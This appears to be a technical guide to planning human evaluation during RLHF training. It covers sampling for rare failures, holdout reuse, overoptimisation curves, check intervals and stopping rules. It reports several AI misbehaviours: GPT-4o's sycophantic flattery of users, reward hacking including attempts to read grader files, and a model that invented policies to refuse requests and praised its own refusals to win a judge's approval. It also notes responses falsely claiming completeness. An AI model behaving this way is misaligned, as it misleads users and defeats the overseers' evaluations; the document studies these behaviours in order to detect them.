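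Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a simpler method, in which the team sorts the responses into five to ten bins by judge score, labels the same share of each bin at random, and averages the human verdicts using the bin sizes as weights. On three datasets of human preferences, using ten bins reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling without bins. With the bins in place, even the best possible linear correction removed only another 1% to 5%. Small sets need fewer bins, because a medical set with 28 labels and ten bins would have fewer than three labels per bin on average.

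The confidence-based allocation picked the best of the 19 systems in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation, so a better average for each system doesn't guarantee a better choice among them. This gives a team choosing among checkpoints another reason to keep the split simple.

### Rare failures

Some failures matter even if they are too rare to affect an average much. Giving dangerous advice in one response out of a thousand changes a model's win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The allocation rule would also assign few labels to rare failures. A failure that occurs 1% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it would get a fifth as many labels as a win rate near 50%.

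If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a sample with no failures shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. If the 28 medical labels included no failures, they would rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean responses needed | Cost at $5 | Cost at $100 |
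|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | $150 | $3,000 |
| 1% | 300 | $1,500 | $30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $15,000 | $300,000 |

A single failure in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The calculation also assumes that raters recognise every failure. If they miss half, the bound for a sample with no recorded failures doubles to 6/n.

Even a low bound on the failure rate can allow a lot of harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April 2025, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them received one response a week, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 50,000 failures a week. Ruling out that rate by random sampling would take 30,000 responses without a failure, which would cost $150,000 with ordinary raters.

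Targeted sampling finds more failures for the same money. Suppose a judge screens 100,000 responses for $1,000 and flags 2,000 as suspicious. People label 300 of the flagged responses and find 60 failures, then label 300 unflagged ones and find none. A random sample of 600 would probably have contained two or three failures, too few to study.

The raw failure rate in the labelled sample is 10%, but flagged responses make up half of the sample and only 2% of the whole. Weighting each group by its true share gives

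0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.4%

Equivalently, the estimate weights each labelled response by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the active sampling rule for judge verdicts. A flagged response stands for about seven responses and an unflagged one for about 327. A single failure among the unflagged responses would have raised the estimate from 0.4% to 0.7%. Finding no failures in 300 unflagged responses rules out only failure rates above 1% among them, so the true overall rate could be as high as about 1.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged responses, so a team that wants a tighter bound should label more of those.

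If people label only flagged responses, the team can learn what the failures look like and that they occur at least 0.4% of the time. This may be enough to stop a release, but it can't show that the model is safe. Prompts that testers write to provoke failures have an unknown chance of appearing in ordinary use, so the results can't be weighted to estimate a failure rate. These prompts are useful for comparing a new model with the old one when both are tested on the same set.

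### How a prompt set wears out

A held-out set gives an unbiased result the first time a team uses it. If the team changes the rubric or the training data in response and tests again on the same prompts, each round fits the model a little more closely to those prompts, even if none of them enters the training data.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to demonstrate the problem. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, and held out half of the examples. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out half but 50% on new data, the best any classifier could do. The analyst had trained the classifier only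 on the other half, but had used the held-out half to help choose the attributes.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, the algorithm compares the answers from the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the analyst can no longer use the held-out set. In the random-data experiment, this prevented the false 63% result.

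The mathematical guarantee allows a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst seldom overfits, but it requires large samples. The experiment used 10,000 held-out examples, and even then its threshold of four percentage points was lower than the proof requires. On a human evaluation with 785 labels, a four-point threshold plus noise would hide most of the differences the team is trying to measure.

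Human evaluations lose reliability with reuse more slowly than this experiment suggests, because raters judge new responses at every checkpoint and a team makes dozens of choices rather than thousands. Even so, by the same calculation as for the winning checkpoint, the best of 100 equally good versions tested on the same 785 prompts will score about 4.5 points too high on average, and new raters would remove only 2.7 of those points. Deliberately fixing the failures found on a set can inflate the results further, and no sampling formula gives an upper limit for that added inflation.

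Replacing a set's prompts is usually cheaper than testing whether the set has worn out. To test it, the team would have to compare the same checkpoint's win rate on the old prompts and on new ones. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,570 human comparisons on each set of prompts, or $15,700 in total.

A team can sensibly keep an open set for everyday work and a sealed set for releases. Anyone can read the open set and use it to find faults. Once someone has changed the training data or the rubric because of a prompt in the open set, the team should replace that prompt. It should also run one checkpoint on both the old and new versions of the set so that earlier results remain comparable. People working on training should never see the sealed prompts and should learn only whether a candidate passed. Dwork and colleagues analyse a similar scheme, SparseValidate, which gives yes-or-no answers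 and closes the set after a fixed number of failures. The team learns something about the sealed set from each failed release test, so it should write a new set after two or three failures, or after any leak.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

Leaving out an evaluation set can do more damage than dividing labels badly among the existing ones. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o generally looked good on offline tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Sycophancy effectively had a weight of zero because no deployment test measured it, and more labels on the existing sets would not have changed that.

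OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its ongoing research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not become part of the release process. Internal testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. Testers also warned that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in the A/B test had liked it.

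The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

On 29 April, OpenAI said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On 2 May, it described the testing and gave a fuller account of the cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

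A dedicated test could have cost about $2,000 with ordinary raters. Neither account gives the rate of sycophantic responses, but if it had doubled from 10% to 20% on suitable prompts, labelling about 200 responses from each model would have had an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The raters would have had to judge whether a response flattered the user or endorsed a bad idea, because asking which response they preferred could have repeated the A/B test's mistake. Some of the prompts should also have been long conversations, because OpenAI's explanation involved interactions over time.

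OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some users opt in to trying certain models before release, and to list known limitations when it announces an update. In its first account, OpenAI also said it would change how it collects feedback to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily than immediate reactions.

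## Deciding how often to run human evaluation

Training reward can keep rising long after a policy's answers have begun to get worse. Human evaluations during the run can catch this decline, but each one costs money and most will show no problem. The right interval between them depends mainly on how quickly quality falls after its peak and how much the wasted training costs.

### How quality rises and falls

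Tracing a decline with human raters would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. They then trained policies against the small models and scored the policies' responses with the large one.

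The reference score typically rose, peaked and then fell. During reinforcement learning it followed

R = z · (a − b · log z)

Here R is the gain over the starting model, z is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The slope is zero at z = e^(a/b − 1), which is the peak. A policy that has moved r times as far as the peak, measured in z, keeps a share r(1 − log r) of its best gain:

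| z relative to the peak | KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the step count, so z grew roughly in proportion to the step count. If the running example followed this pattern and peaked at step 1,500, it would lose 11% of its gain by step 2,250 and 39% by step 3,000.

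A human check would probably miss the early part of this decline. Suppose the best checkpoint leads the starting model by one point on the reward-model scale, which corresponds to a 73% win rate. The checkpoint from step 2,250 would win about 47% of comparisons against the best one, and a check with 785 comparisons would detect the difference only a third of the time. By step 3,000 the win rate would be about 40%, and the same check would almost certainly detect the difference.

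Larger reward models and more preference data reduced overoptimisation. The reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their reference may share errors with the models trained on its labels, and it can't show where those labels differ from what people want.

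Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the policy straight from preference pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three of these methods to train models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates still rose and then fell, and many runs that were free to move far from the starting model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. In those runs, a first check halfway through would have come after the peak. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was a useful guide to the win rate.

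### What changes when preference data is refreshed

In iterated RLHF, the team collects new preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrains the reward model and then trains the policy again. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k rounds that each cover an equal share of the distance:

R = z · (a − b · log z + b · log k)

This implies that four rounds could reach four times the peak gain of one round if a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions.

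Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, training a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps per round. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters and provided the reference score. Every 300 steps, they scored responses to 2,000 held-out instructions. The gap between the training reward and the reference score narrowed from round to round, but the gains shrank after the third. Training the reward model on the preference data from all rounds worked best.

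The risk was greatest in the first round, where the reference score fell below the starting model's beyond a KL divergence of about 200. In the fourth round, policies trained on refreshed data stayed above the starting model's score. A team should therefore run human evaluation most often in the first round, when the reward model has seen the least data.

Delaying a human check also does more damage if the next round continues from the current policy. Wolf and colleagues found that policies trained this way often failed to recover once they had overoptimised. Restarting each round from the original supervised model was the most reliable option, though it discards some of what the policy has learned. A team that continues from the latest policy should run a human check before each new round and return to an earlier checkpoint if quality has fallen.

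### Measuring the interval by how far the policy has moved

Steps are a poor measure of the risk when the policy moves at an uneven pace. Suppose z reaches 6 by step 1,000, and a KL penalty then slows the policy so that z reaches only 9 by step 3,000. Spacing six checks 1.5 apart in z would put four of them in the first 1,000 steps, whereas spacing them 500 steps apart would put only two there.

KL divergence also has drawbacks as a measure. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the best. Quality rose and then fell under both methods, but at much higher KL divergence under reinforcement learning, so a safe limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, well-aimed change to the policy can alter its behaviour a great deal, and that some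 large changes don't affect quality.

The training reward can serve as a second measure. When Gao and colleagues plotted the reference score against the training reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. A team can run a check whenever either z or the training reward has risen by a set amount since the last check, and set a maximum number of steps between checks in case neither rises enough. The team still needs to choose those amounts.

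### Balancing checks against wasted training

The interval between checks is easiest to calculate in training steps. At each check, raters compare the newest checkpoint with the best earlier one. Let c be the cost of a check, h the chance that a decline begins in any 100 steps, d the cost of 100 steps of training after a decline has begun, and q the chance that a check detects the decline.

If the team checks every T hundred steps, the checks cost c/T per 100 steps. A decline begins, on average, halfway between two checks, so the next one is T/2 away. The team needs an average of 1/q checks to detect the decline, which adds another (1/q − 1) intervals. The average delay is therefore T(1/q − 1/2), and the total cost per 100 steps is

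c/T + h · d · T · (1/q − 1/2)

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

T = √[ c / (h · d · (1/q − 1/2)) ]

In the running example, a check with 785 comparisons costs $3,925 and detects a five-point difference 80% of the time. Suppose h is 2%, which gives a 45% chance of a decline at some point in 3,000 steps. Suppose also that 100 steps cost $10,000, the price of 500 chips at $2 an hour for ten hours. Then

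T = √[3,925 / (0.02 × 10,000 × 0.75)] ≈ 5.1

or about 510 steps. The team could round this to 500, which gives five checks during the run and a sixth at the end.

| Assumption changed | Best interval |
|---|---|
| None | 510 steps |
| Chance of a decline is 0.5% per 100 steps | 1,020 steps |
| Chance of a decline is 8% per 100 steps | 260 steps |
| Training costs $1,000 per 100 steps | 1,620 steps |
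| Training costs $50,000 per 100 steps | 230 steps |

Because the best interval depends on the square root of h, the team can be wrong about h by a factor of four and still choose an interval within a factor of two of the best. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%.

Factories face the same choice when they decide how often to sample a production line. Goel, Jain and Wu (1968) describe a way to find the cheapest control chart design under a model that Duncan published in 1956. Their method includes an explicit equation for the sampling interval. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986) proposes changing the interval when the rate of disturbances changes. An RLHF team could similarly adjust how often it runs human evaluation after changing its reward model or training data.

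The hardest number to estimate is h. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) found that the onset of reward hacking in coding tasks varied substantially between training recipes and even between repeated runs of the same recipe, and that the initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict it. They built a simulator that learns from a few smaller runs and predicts a range of likely onset steps. When they used it to choose the order of training tasks, they found orders that allowed training to run 96.6% longer without hacking.

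Without such a simulator, a team can estimate h from its own past runs. Three runs of 3,000 steps each with no decline contain 90 blocks of 100 steps, so by the 3/n rule used earlier for rare failures, h is probably below 3.3%. This holds only if the human checks in those runs were good enough to detect a decline.

### Slow ratings, released models and changing risks

If ratings take L hundred steps to arrive and training continues in the meantime, a decline wastes another d · L. Shortening the interval between evaluations doesn't reduce this waste, so the best value of T stays the same.

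In a long training run, waiting a week (1,680 steps) for ratings would cost an average of $3,360 per 100 steps, more than twice the $1,535 that the formula gives for checks and wasted training together. Getting ratings back in a day would save $2,880 per 100 steps, or $14,400 over a 500-step interval, so a team could afford to pay several times the usual price for fast ratings. Pausing the run for the week would cost even more, because $168,000 worth of computing time would go unused.

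In the 3,000-step example, if ratings take a week to collect, those for any checkpoint after about step 1,300 would arrive after the run had finished. They could help the team choose a checkpoint but couldn't save any training time.

If the team releases checkpoints during training, it also has to count harm to users. Suppose a decline would cause $40,000 of harm per 100 steps on top of the $10,000 of wasted training. Then d rises to $50,000 and the best interval falls to 230 steps. If the team releases a model only at the end, the harm depends on the final evaluation, and more frequent checks during training can't replace a careful release test.

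The formula works best when a decline is unlikely within any one interval. If h were 20%, the best interval would be 160 steps, with about a 30% chance of a decline in each, and the approximation would overstate the losses. The formula also assumes that h and q are constant. In practice, a decline becomes more likely as the policy moves away from the responses its reward model learned from, which is a reason to check more often later in a round. The value of q starts low and rises. In the earlier example, a check detected the decline a third of the time at step 2,250 and almost always at step 3,000.

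If the interval is longer than the rest of the run, the team should wait for the final evaluation. The team would have to save checkpoints more often for an interval shorter than 100 steps.

### Stopping after two successive declines

A simple stopping rule is to end a training run when its evaluation score falls at two checks in a row. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule for platforms that train models for many customers on shared hardware. When the system stops a job, it keeps the job's best checkpoint and gives the hardware to other jobs.

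The stopping rule was tested in a simulator with 200 jobs, 80% of which were RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it rose to the end. The rule caught 99.3% of the declining runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss leveled off caught 38.3% of the declining runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones.

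The computing time saved depended heavily on how often the system evaluated each job. The table applies the simulated savings to the running example, in which 3,000 steps cost $300,000 and each human check costs $3,925.

| Interval, as a share of the run | Steps | Human checks before the end | Cost of the checks | Computing time saved in the simulation | Value of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
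| 5% | 150 | 19 | $74,575 | 24.1% | $72,300 |
| 10% | 300 | 9 | $35,325 | 14.8% | $44,400 |
| 15% | 450 | 6 | $23,550 | 9.9% | $29,700 |
| 20% | 600 | 4 | $15,700 | 4.8% | $14,400 |
| 30% | 900 | 3 | $11,775 | 0.7% | $2,100 |

With evaluations at 30%, 60% and 90% of the run, the rule could rarely detect two declines before the last evaluation, when little of the run was left to save. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent evaluation can save more computing time than it uses, but their evaluations took one to five minutes of computing time. At human prices, evaluating every 5% of the run costs slightly more than it saves, and intervals of 10% to 15% do best. These intervals are somewhat shorter than the 510 steps from the formula, partly because declines were more common in the simulation.

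These dollar figures are only a rough guide. The savings are averages over a mix of jobs, some of which were not RLHF runs. No people rated any responses, and the scores came from idealised curves with random noise. Zhang and colleagues say the rule still needs testing on records of real training runs.

Noise is a bigger problem with small human evaluations. When the standard deviation of the noise was 0.05, about the standard error of a win rate from 100 comparisons, the rule stopped 7.2% of healthy runs. When the standard deviation was 0.12, it stopped 14% of them.

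The simulated healthy runs also improved throughout, whereas real policies often level off. If six checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the rule has a 52% chance of stopping the run by the sixth check. Stopping a policy that has levelled off does no harm, but the rule could also end a run that is still improving, but too slowly for the checks to detect. After two declines, a team using human ratings should compare the newest checkpoint directly with the best one before stopping the run.

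### Checks triggered by warning signs

Automated measurements can show when to bring a human check forward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

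The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. It also keeps the reward model's win rate below 65% and aims for 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement rose again. One failure and three successes are weak evidence for the exact threshold, and another reward model would need its own. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of quality, because people may spend more time with a model that flatters them.

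Disagreement between judges can also trigger human evaluation. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a procedure for safety judges in which a reference judge measures how much a failure rate changes during training. If the 95% interval for the change includes zero, the run goes to a human audit. The run also goes to an audit if a second reference judge measures a significant rise, because the first may miss the same failures as the judge that supplies the reward.

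Other warning signs come from the responses or from inside the models. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tracks average response length alongside the training reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes two other methods: testing controlled changes to the policy's responses, and using an index to detect responses far from the usual clusters in a reward model's internal representation. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping a run when a detector found signs of reward hacking gave better win rates than using a KL penalty, although GPT-4 was the judge. The exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap could also serve as triggers.

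In the running example, the team could order a human check if any of these things happened:

- The gap between the training judge's and the evaluation judge's win rates grows by five points.
- The average response becomes 20% longer.
- The training reward rises twice as fast as it has recently.

These thresholds are starting points to adjust after each run. With 5,000 comparisons per judge at each checkpoint, a five-point change in the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance alone will rarely trigger a check. The two judges would cost $100 per checkpoint and $3,000 for the whole run.

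Good triggers allow longer gaps between scheduled checks. If they catch three quarters of declines quickly, scheduled checks need to find only the remaining quarter. The effective value of h then falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the best interval doubles to about 1,020 steps.

A team still needs some scheduled checks, however good its triggers seem. If two judges make the same mistake, there is no gap between them, and a policy can get worse without its answers getting longer or its reward suddenly rising. If people rate only the checkpoints that trigger an alarm, the team can't find out how many declines the triggers miss, so it would have no basis for the figure of three quarters.

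### False alarms from repeated checks

Suppose the policy has levelled off and the team runs five independent tests at the 5% significance level. The chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Half of these false results would look like improvements, so the chance of at least one false decline is about 12%. Reusing prompts or comparing every checkpoint with the same earlier one makes the tests less independent, which usually lowers these chances somewhat.

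The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, lowers the level for each test to 1%. Keeping 80% power then requires about 1,170 comparisons per check instead of 785. Each check costs about $5,850, and the five together cost about $9,600 more than without the correction.

Repeating only the checks that show a significant decline is cheaper. The team collects another 785 comparisons on new prompts and acts only if they also show a significant decline. When the policy is stable, the chance of a false alarm over five checks falls below 1%, and the repeats cost less than $1,000 on average. However, the chance of detecting a five-point decline falls from 80% to 64% at each check, although a decline that continues will be easier to detect at the next one.

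How much protection a team needs against false alarms depends on what it does after an alarm. A few false alarms are acceptable if the team only pauses briefly to collect more ratings, but ordering $500,000 of new preference data because of one significant result would be reckless.

False alarms also affect the choice between small, frequent checks and large, infrequent ones. The table gives the best interval for each check size, with the same h and d as before and a five-point decline to detect.

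| Comparisons per check | Power | Best interval | Checks and wasted training, per 100 steps | Chance of a false result during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 130 steps | $1,530 | 68% |
| 500 | 61% | 330 steps | $1,510 | 37% |
| 785 | 80% | 510 steps | $1,535 | 23% |
| 1,500 | 97% | 840 steps | $1,780 | 14% |

The cost is almost the same for checks of 200 to 785 comparisons, so larger checks are better because they raise fewer false alarms. Small checks can still detect a steep decline, so they make more sense when the team expects one.

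### Schedules that developers have reported

Developers mostly describe human evaluation of finished candidate models rather than checks during a training run. The InstructGPT win rates given earlier came from a final evaluation. Wolf and colleagues trace iterated RLHF to a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Bai's team collected new preferences between rounds because their reward model was unreliable at high scores, and they restarted each round from the supervised model.

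OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its May 2025 account of the sycophancy problem, and it evaluated each candidate before launch. More frequent checks would not have prevented the sycophantic release, because testers had already raised doubts about the update and OpenAI launched it anyway.

Meta produced seven versions of its character model between January and July 2024, before the public launch. At each step, raters compared the new version with the previous one and usually found little difference. Nie and colleagues report human win rates of 50.2% to 52.5% and reward-model win rates of 53.6% to 57.6%. Detecting a 52.5% win rate with 80% power takes more than 3,100 comparisons. But over four updates, the human win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% to 46.2%, a change that a much smaller evaluation could detect.

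After launch, Meta tested each version on live users for seven days, usually sending 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one. Seven of the eight versions released over about nine months increased engagement. These tests measured real use, but a harmful version could reach many people before the test ended.

Automated checks run much more often. *Rufus-Air* scored responses to held-out prompts with a reward model every five steps, without new human labels. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), researchers audited records of 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions every one to three days. They looked for attempts to read the grader's files and for large groups of sessions with identical scores. They also reconstructed the work from the three best sessions in each environment to check what that work actually did. Such an audit can find cheating that a preference rating would miss, but it does not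 measure which answers people prefer.

Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, produces a new checkpoint every five hours and draws its reward from users' interactions with the current one. Human ratings that took a week to collect would be for a model more than 30 checkpoints old.

| Source | Timing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Each release candidate | Automated tests, expert testers and a live trial |
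| Nie and colleagues, before launch | Each version, about once a month | Human comparisons and reward-model win rates |
| Nie and colleagues, after launch | Each version, about once a month | Reward-model win rates, then a seven-day live test |
| *Rufus-Air* | Every five steps | Reward-model score on held-out prompts |
| *Avalon-M1* | Every one to three days | Audits of training records |
| Cursor | New checkpoint every five hours | Reward from live users |

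These schedules reflect different products and training speeds, and a developer's choice of interval is not evidence that another would have worked less well. EvalStop compared intervals directly, but only in simulation. After a run that ended in a decline, a team can make a similar comparison by having people rate several earlier saved checkpoints, estimating when the decline began, and working out how soon each possible schedule would have caught it. Rating six checkpoints would cost $23,550, about the same as the six checks in the 500-step schedule, and would give the team a better estimate of h for its next run.

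## A complete evaluation budget worked through

With $35,000, the team in the running example can pay for regular human checks, a final comparison and a search for serious failures. Training costs $300,000 at the price assumed earlier, so evaluation adds about 12%.

| Item | Amount | Cost | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge comparisons | 2,000 at each of 30 checkpoints | $600 | Whether to bring a human check forward |
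| Scheduled human checks | Five of 785 comparisons | $19,625 | Whether the newest checkpoint is worse than the best earlier one |
| Check held in reserve | 785 comparisons | $3,925 | Whether an alarm was real |
| Final choice | 1,500 comparisons on new prompts | $7,500 | Which checkpoint is best, and whether it beats the model in use |
| Audit | 670 responses | $3,350 | Whether a serious failure occurs more than about 0.45% of the time |
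| Total | | $35,000 | |

The interval formula gave about 510 steps between checks, so the team runs them at steps 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500. On the same assumptions, at least one check will raise an alarm in a little under half of runs, so the plan needs a reserve.

The table leaves out two requirements. Ratings have to come back within a day so that the later checks can still affect training. Forty raters can meet this deadline with about 20 comparisons each if the team books them in advance. The team also needs 6,880 prompts that have never been in the training data, assuming each human rating uses a new one.

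### Decision rules

The team writes its rules down before training starts, so that nobody can reinterpret a disappointing result later.

| Measurement | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate against the model in use, every 100 steps | At least five points below its peak at two checkpoints in a row | Bring the next human check forward |
| Average response length, every 100 steps | 20% longer than at the last human check | Bring the next human check forward |
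| Human check against the best earlier checkpoint, every 500 steps | Newest checkpoint wins 53.5% or more | Make it the new checkpoint to beat |
| | Between 46.5% and 53.5% | Continue with the same checkpoint to beat |
| | 46.5% or less | Repeat the check on new prompts |
| Repeated check | 46.5% or less again | Stop and return to the checkpoint to beat |
| | More than 46.5% | Continue to the next scheduled check |
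| Final comparison with the model in use | 53.6% or more, and a clean audit | Release |

The first rule requires two checkpoints in a row because a single low score may be due to chance. Lyu and colleagues used a similar rule, counting a flaw as exploited only when its rate had risen by at least five points at two successive evaluations. Moving a check earlier doesn't add to the budget, since the team moves the later ones too.

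The list leaves out a flat training reward because a team that stopped at the first plateau could abandon a run that was still improving. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, reports that the training score can lag behind real capability by 50 to 100 steps.

Training continues while raters repeat a check, because the team pays for the chips either way and the alarm may be false. If a false alarm uses up the reserve, the team pays to check a second alarm with money from the last scheduled check. The team may not spend the money for the final comparison or the audit on anything else.

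Someone should also read about 50 responses at each human check. In their study of reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues trained a small Llama model that learned to refuse a request, invent a policy forbidding it and then praise its own refusal. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave these responses high scores. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose the model's responses over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The researchers found this pattern by reading the output, where it appeared consistently across the more than 100 examples they inspected.

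### Looking at ratings before they are complete

Verdicts arrive throughout the day, but acting as soon as an ordinary significance test looks decisive causes many false alarms. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes 10,000 simulations of equally good systems. Checking a 95% confidence interval after every batch and stopping at the first apparent winner gave a false result 16.38% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single planned look. In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), 200 looks at six tied models produced a wrong ranking in 30% to 51% of runs.

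The simplest safeguard is to leave the results unopened until all 785 are in. The alternative is a test designed for continuous monitoring, which works like a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary $1 and bets 20% of what it has against the new checkpoint on each comparison. The money is multiplied by 1.2 when the new checkpoint loses and by 0.8 when it wins. If the two checkpoints are equally good, the bets are fair and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most one in 40, however often the team looks, so reaching $40 is evidence that the new checkpoint is worse.

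If the new checkpoint wins only 40% of comparisons, the money reaches $40 after about 183 comparisons, and the check costs about $915 instead of $3,925. But if it wins 45%, the money doesn't grow at all with 20% bets, and reaching $40 with 10% bets takes about 740 comparisons. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) avoid guessing the right bet size by averaging over many bet sizes. Their method, SOLD, also uses an automated judge. SOLD decides whether an update has improved accuracy, reduced it or left it roughly unchanged, within a chosen tolerance.

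SOLD needed fewer labels than the alternatives in simulations and on two question-answering datasets. Zhou and colleagues also found a problem with sending people mostly uncertain items, although this is efficient when the number of labels is fixed. If people rarely label the judge's confident verdicts, a single confident error gets a very large weight, so every bet has to be small in case such an error turns up. In their experiments, the usual minimum-variance allocation needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. They tested right-or-wrong answers rather than preferences, so a team should try the method on old ratings before using it to stop a run.

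### An alarm at step 2,000

In this invented example, the judge compares every checkpoint with the model in use, and people compare the newest checkpoint with the best earlier one.

| Step | Judge's win rate | Opponent in the human check | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 53% | Starting model | 58% |
| 1,000 | 57% | Step 500 | 55% |
| 1,500 | 60% | Step 1,000 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 64% | Step 1,000 | 45% |

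The judge's score rises throughout, so it never triggers an early check. The human ratings for step 2,000 arrive when training has reached about step 2,240, and they show a significant decline. The team spends its reserve on 785 new comparisons, and the checkpoint from step 2,000 wins 46% of them. This second result is the fairer estimate of the decline, because the team would not have repeated the check if the first result had been higher. The team stops the run at about step 2,480, with $52,000 of the training budget unspent.

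To find the cause, the team runs the judge on the same 785 comparisons, for about $8, and reads those where the judge preferred step 2,000 but the human rater preferred step 1,000. Suppose many of the newer responses end by assuring the reader that the answer is complete and correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) documents this habit in policies trained on rubrics. The researchers graded the responses again with instructions not to reward such claims, and the scores fell. By step 600 of one run, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer separate good responses from bad ones on those prompts.

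Changing the judge's instructions may not fix it. Liu and colleagues rewrote their reference judge's prompt several times to target the false refusals, but the judge still failed to detect them. The team can use the revised judge for training but needs people to confirm the result.

The team goes back to step 1,000 instead of step 1,500. The 51% result at step 1,500 doesn't rule out a small decline, and in earlier work on iterated RLHF, overoptimised policies often failed to recover. The team spends the remaining $52,000 on another 520 steps and uses the fifth check, which is still available, to compare the result with step 1,000.

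### The sealed set and the release

An evaluation lead who doesn't work on training keeps 2,170 sealed prompts, 1,500 for the final choice and 670 for the audit. Raters see them only during the final evaluation, and the training team learns only which checkpoint won and whether it passed. If the training team needs to see a failed response to fix the problem, the evaluation lead removes that prompt from the set.

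Raters use the first 750 prompts to compare the two finalists and the other 750 to compare the winner with the model in use. Each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a 55.1% win rate. The second comparison needs its own prompts because the winner may have been lucky on the first set. *Autorubric*, for example, reports the best of ten checkpoints on 81 validation prompts and acknowledges that these scores do not independently confirm an improvement. If only one finalist remains, raters compare it with the model in use on all 1,500 prompts, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a 53.6% win rate.

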